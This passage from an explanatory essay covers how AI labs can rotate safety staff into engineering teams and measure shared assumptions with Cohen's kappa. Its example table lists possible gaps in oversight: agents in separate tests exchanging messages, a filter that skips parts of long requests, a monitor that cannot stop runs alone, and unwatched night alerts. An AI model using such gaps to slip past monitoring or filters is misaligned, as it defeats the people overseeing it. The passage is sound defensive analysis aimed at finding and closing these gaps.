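Rotation can build up a lot of shared experience while taking a fixed share of safety staff's time, provided people stay long enough for the lab to benefit. Suppose a lab has 40 safety staff and always has five of them working in engineering teams, which takes up one-eighth of the safety department's capacity. Each year a quarter of the safety staff leave the lab, and new hires who have never worked in its engineering teams replace them.

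If there are five places and each stay lasts 12 months, five people a year return with engineering experience. The number of experienced people grows until as many leave each year as return. With 25% annual turnover, this happens at 20 people, because 25% of 20 is five. If stays last eight months, the same five places produce 7.5 returning people a year, and the number settles at 30.

| Length of stay | People returning each year | Experienced after five years | Experienced in the long run |
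|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | About 15 | 20 |
| 8 months | 7.5 | About 23 | 30 |

Shorter stays reach more people without adding to the safety department's burden, but they make more work for the engineering teams. With eight-month stays instead of 12-month ones, those teams have to train 50% more newcomers each year. If someone needs three months to become useful, a 12-month stay leaves nine productive months and an eight-month stay only five. In this example, if stays were shorter than about seven months, the lab would run out of safety staff who had not yet done a rotation.

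Turnover matters at least as much as the length of the stay. If 40% of safety staff left each year, the 12-month scheme would settle at 12 or 13 experienced people instead of 20. Knowledge of a lab's training systems may also go out of date within two years, and in the example with 25% turnover, more than half of the experienced people would have been back for longer than that.

The calculation gives the number of people but doesn't measure what they learned. Someone who spends eight months tidying documentation for an engineering team will learn little of use. In a 1977 study of European multinational companies, Anders Edström and Galbraith found that transferring managers could fill vacancies and also create a network of personal contacts across a company. A lab could build a similar network if people returning from engineering teams keep talking to their former colleagues. People who rotate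 will also need their pay and promotion protected, as American officers in joint posts do, or ambitious people will avoid going.

### Checking whether two groups share assumptions

A lab can look directly for places where safety staff and engineers hold different assumptions about a system. A liaison collects 20 short statements about the system, ten from each group, and asks each group to mark all of them true or false without consulting the other. Suppose the answers are as follows.

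| | Engineers say true | Engineers say false |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff say true | 11 | 4 |
| Safety staff say false | 2 | 3 |

The groups agree on 14 of the 20 statements, or 70%, but they would often have agreed by chance because both marked most statements true. Cohen's kappa, a measure proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960, corrects for this. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

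Safety staff marked 75% of the statements true, and engineers marked 65% true. If they had given these answers at random, both would have said true 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75% of the time, and both would have said false 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of the time. Chance alone would therefore give 57.5% agreement. Kappa compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

(0.70 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.29

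The groups are only about 29% of the way from chance agreement to complete agreement.

The score can show that there is a problem, but the six disputed statements show what the problem is. They might look like this:

| Statement | Who believes it | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate tests cannot exchange messages | Safety staff | Try to pass a message between two tests |
| The filter reads every request in full | Safety staff | Send a very long harmful request |
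| The monitor can stop a run without human help | Safety staff | Trigger it on a harmless run |
| Customers will get the snapshot that evaluators tested | Safety staff | Compare the two files |
| Safety staff have reviewed the new training reward | Engineers | Find the record of the review |
| Someone on the safety team reads alerts at night | Engineers | Send a test alert at 3 a.m. |

In this example, each group believes in protections that the other is supposed to provide. The group doing the work says they do not exist and is probably right, so all six disputes may be gaps in the lab's defences. A lab that only wanted a higher score could add ten obvious statements that everyone marks true. This would raise agreement to 80% and kappa to about 0.38 without closing any of the six gaps.

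Some disputes will turn out to be about wording. "The model has no internet access" may mean that it cannot open a web page, or that no connection leaves the sandbox at all. People back from a rotation should notice such differences quickly because they have worked in both groups. Groups should also let members answer privately before agreeing on a joint answer, or a senior person's view may hide a disagreement inside the group.

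Both groups can be wrong about the 14 statements they agree on. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's teams all seem to have believed that the agents' tasks were possible to complete. The liaison should therefore also have someone test a few of the agreed statements, starting with those that would do the most damage if they were wrong.
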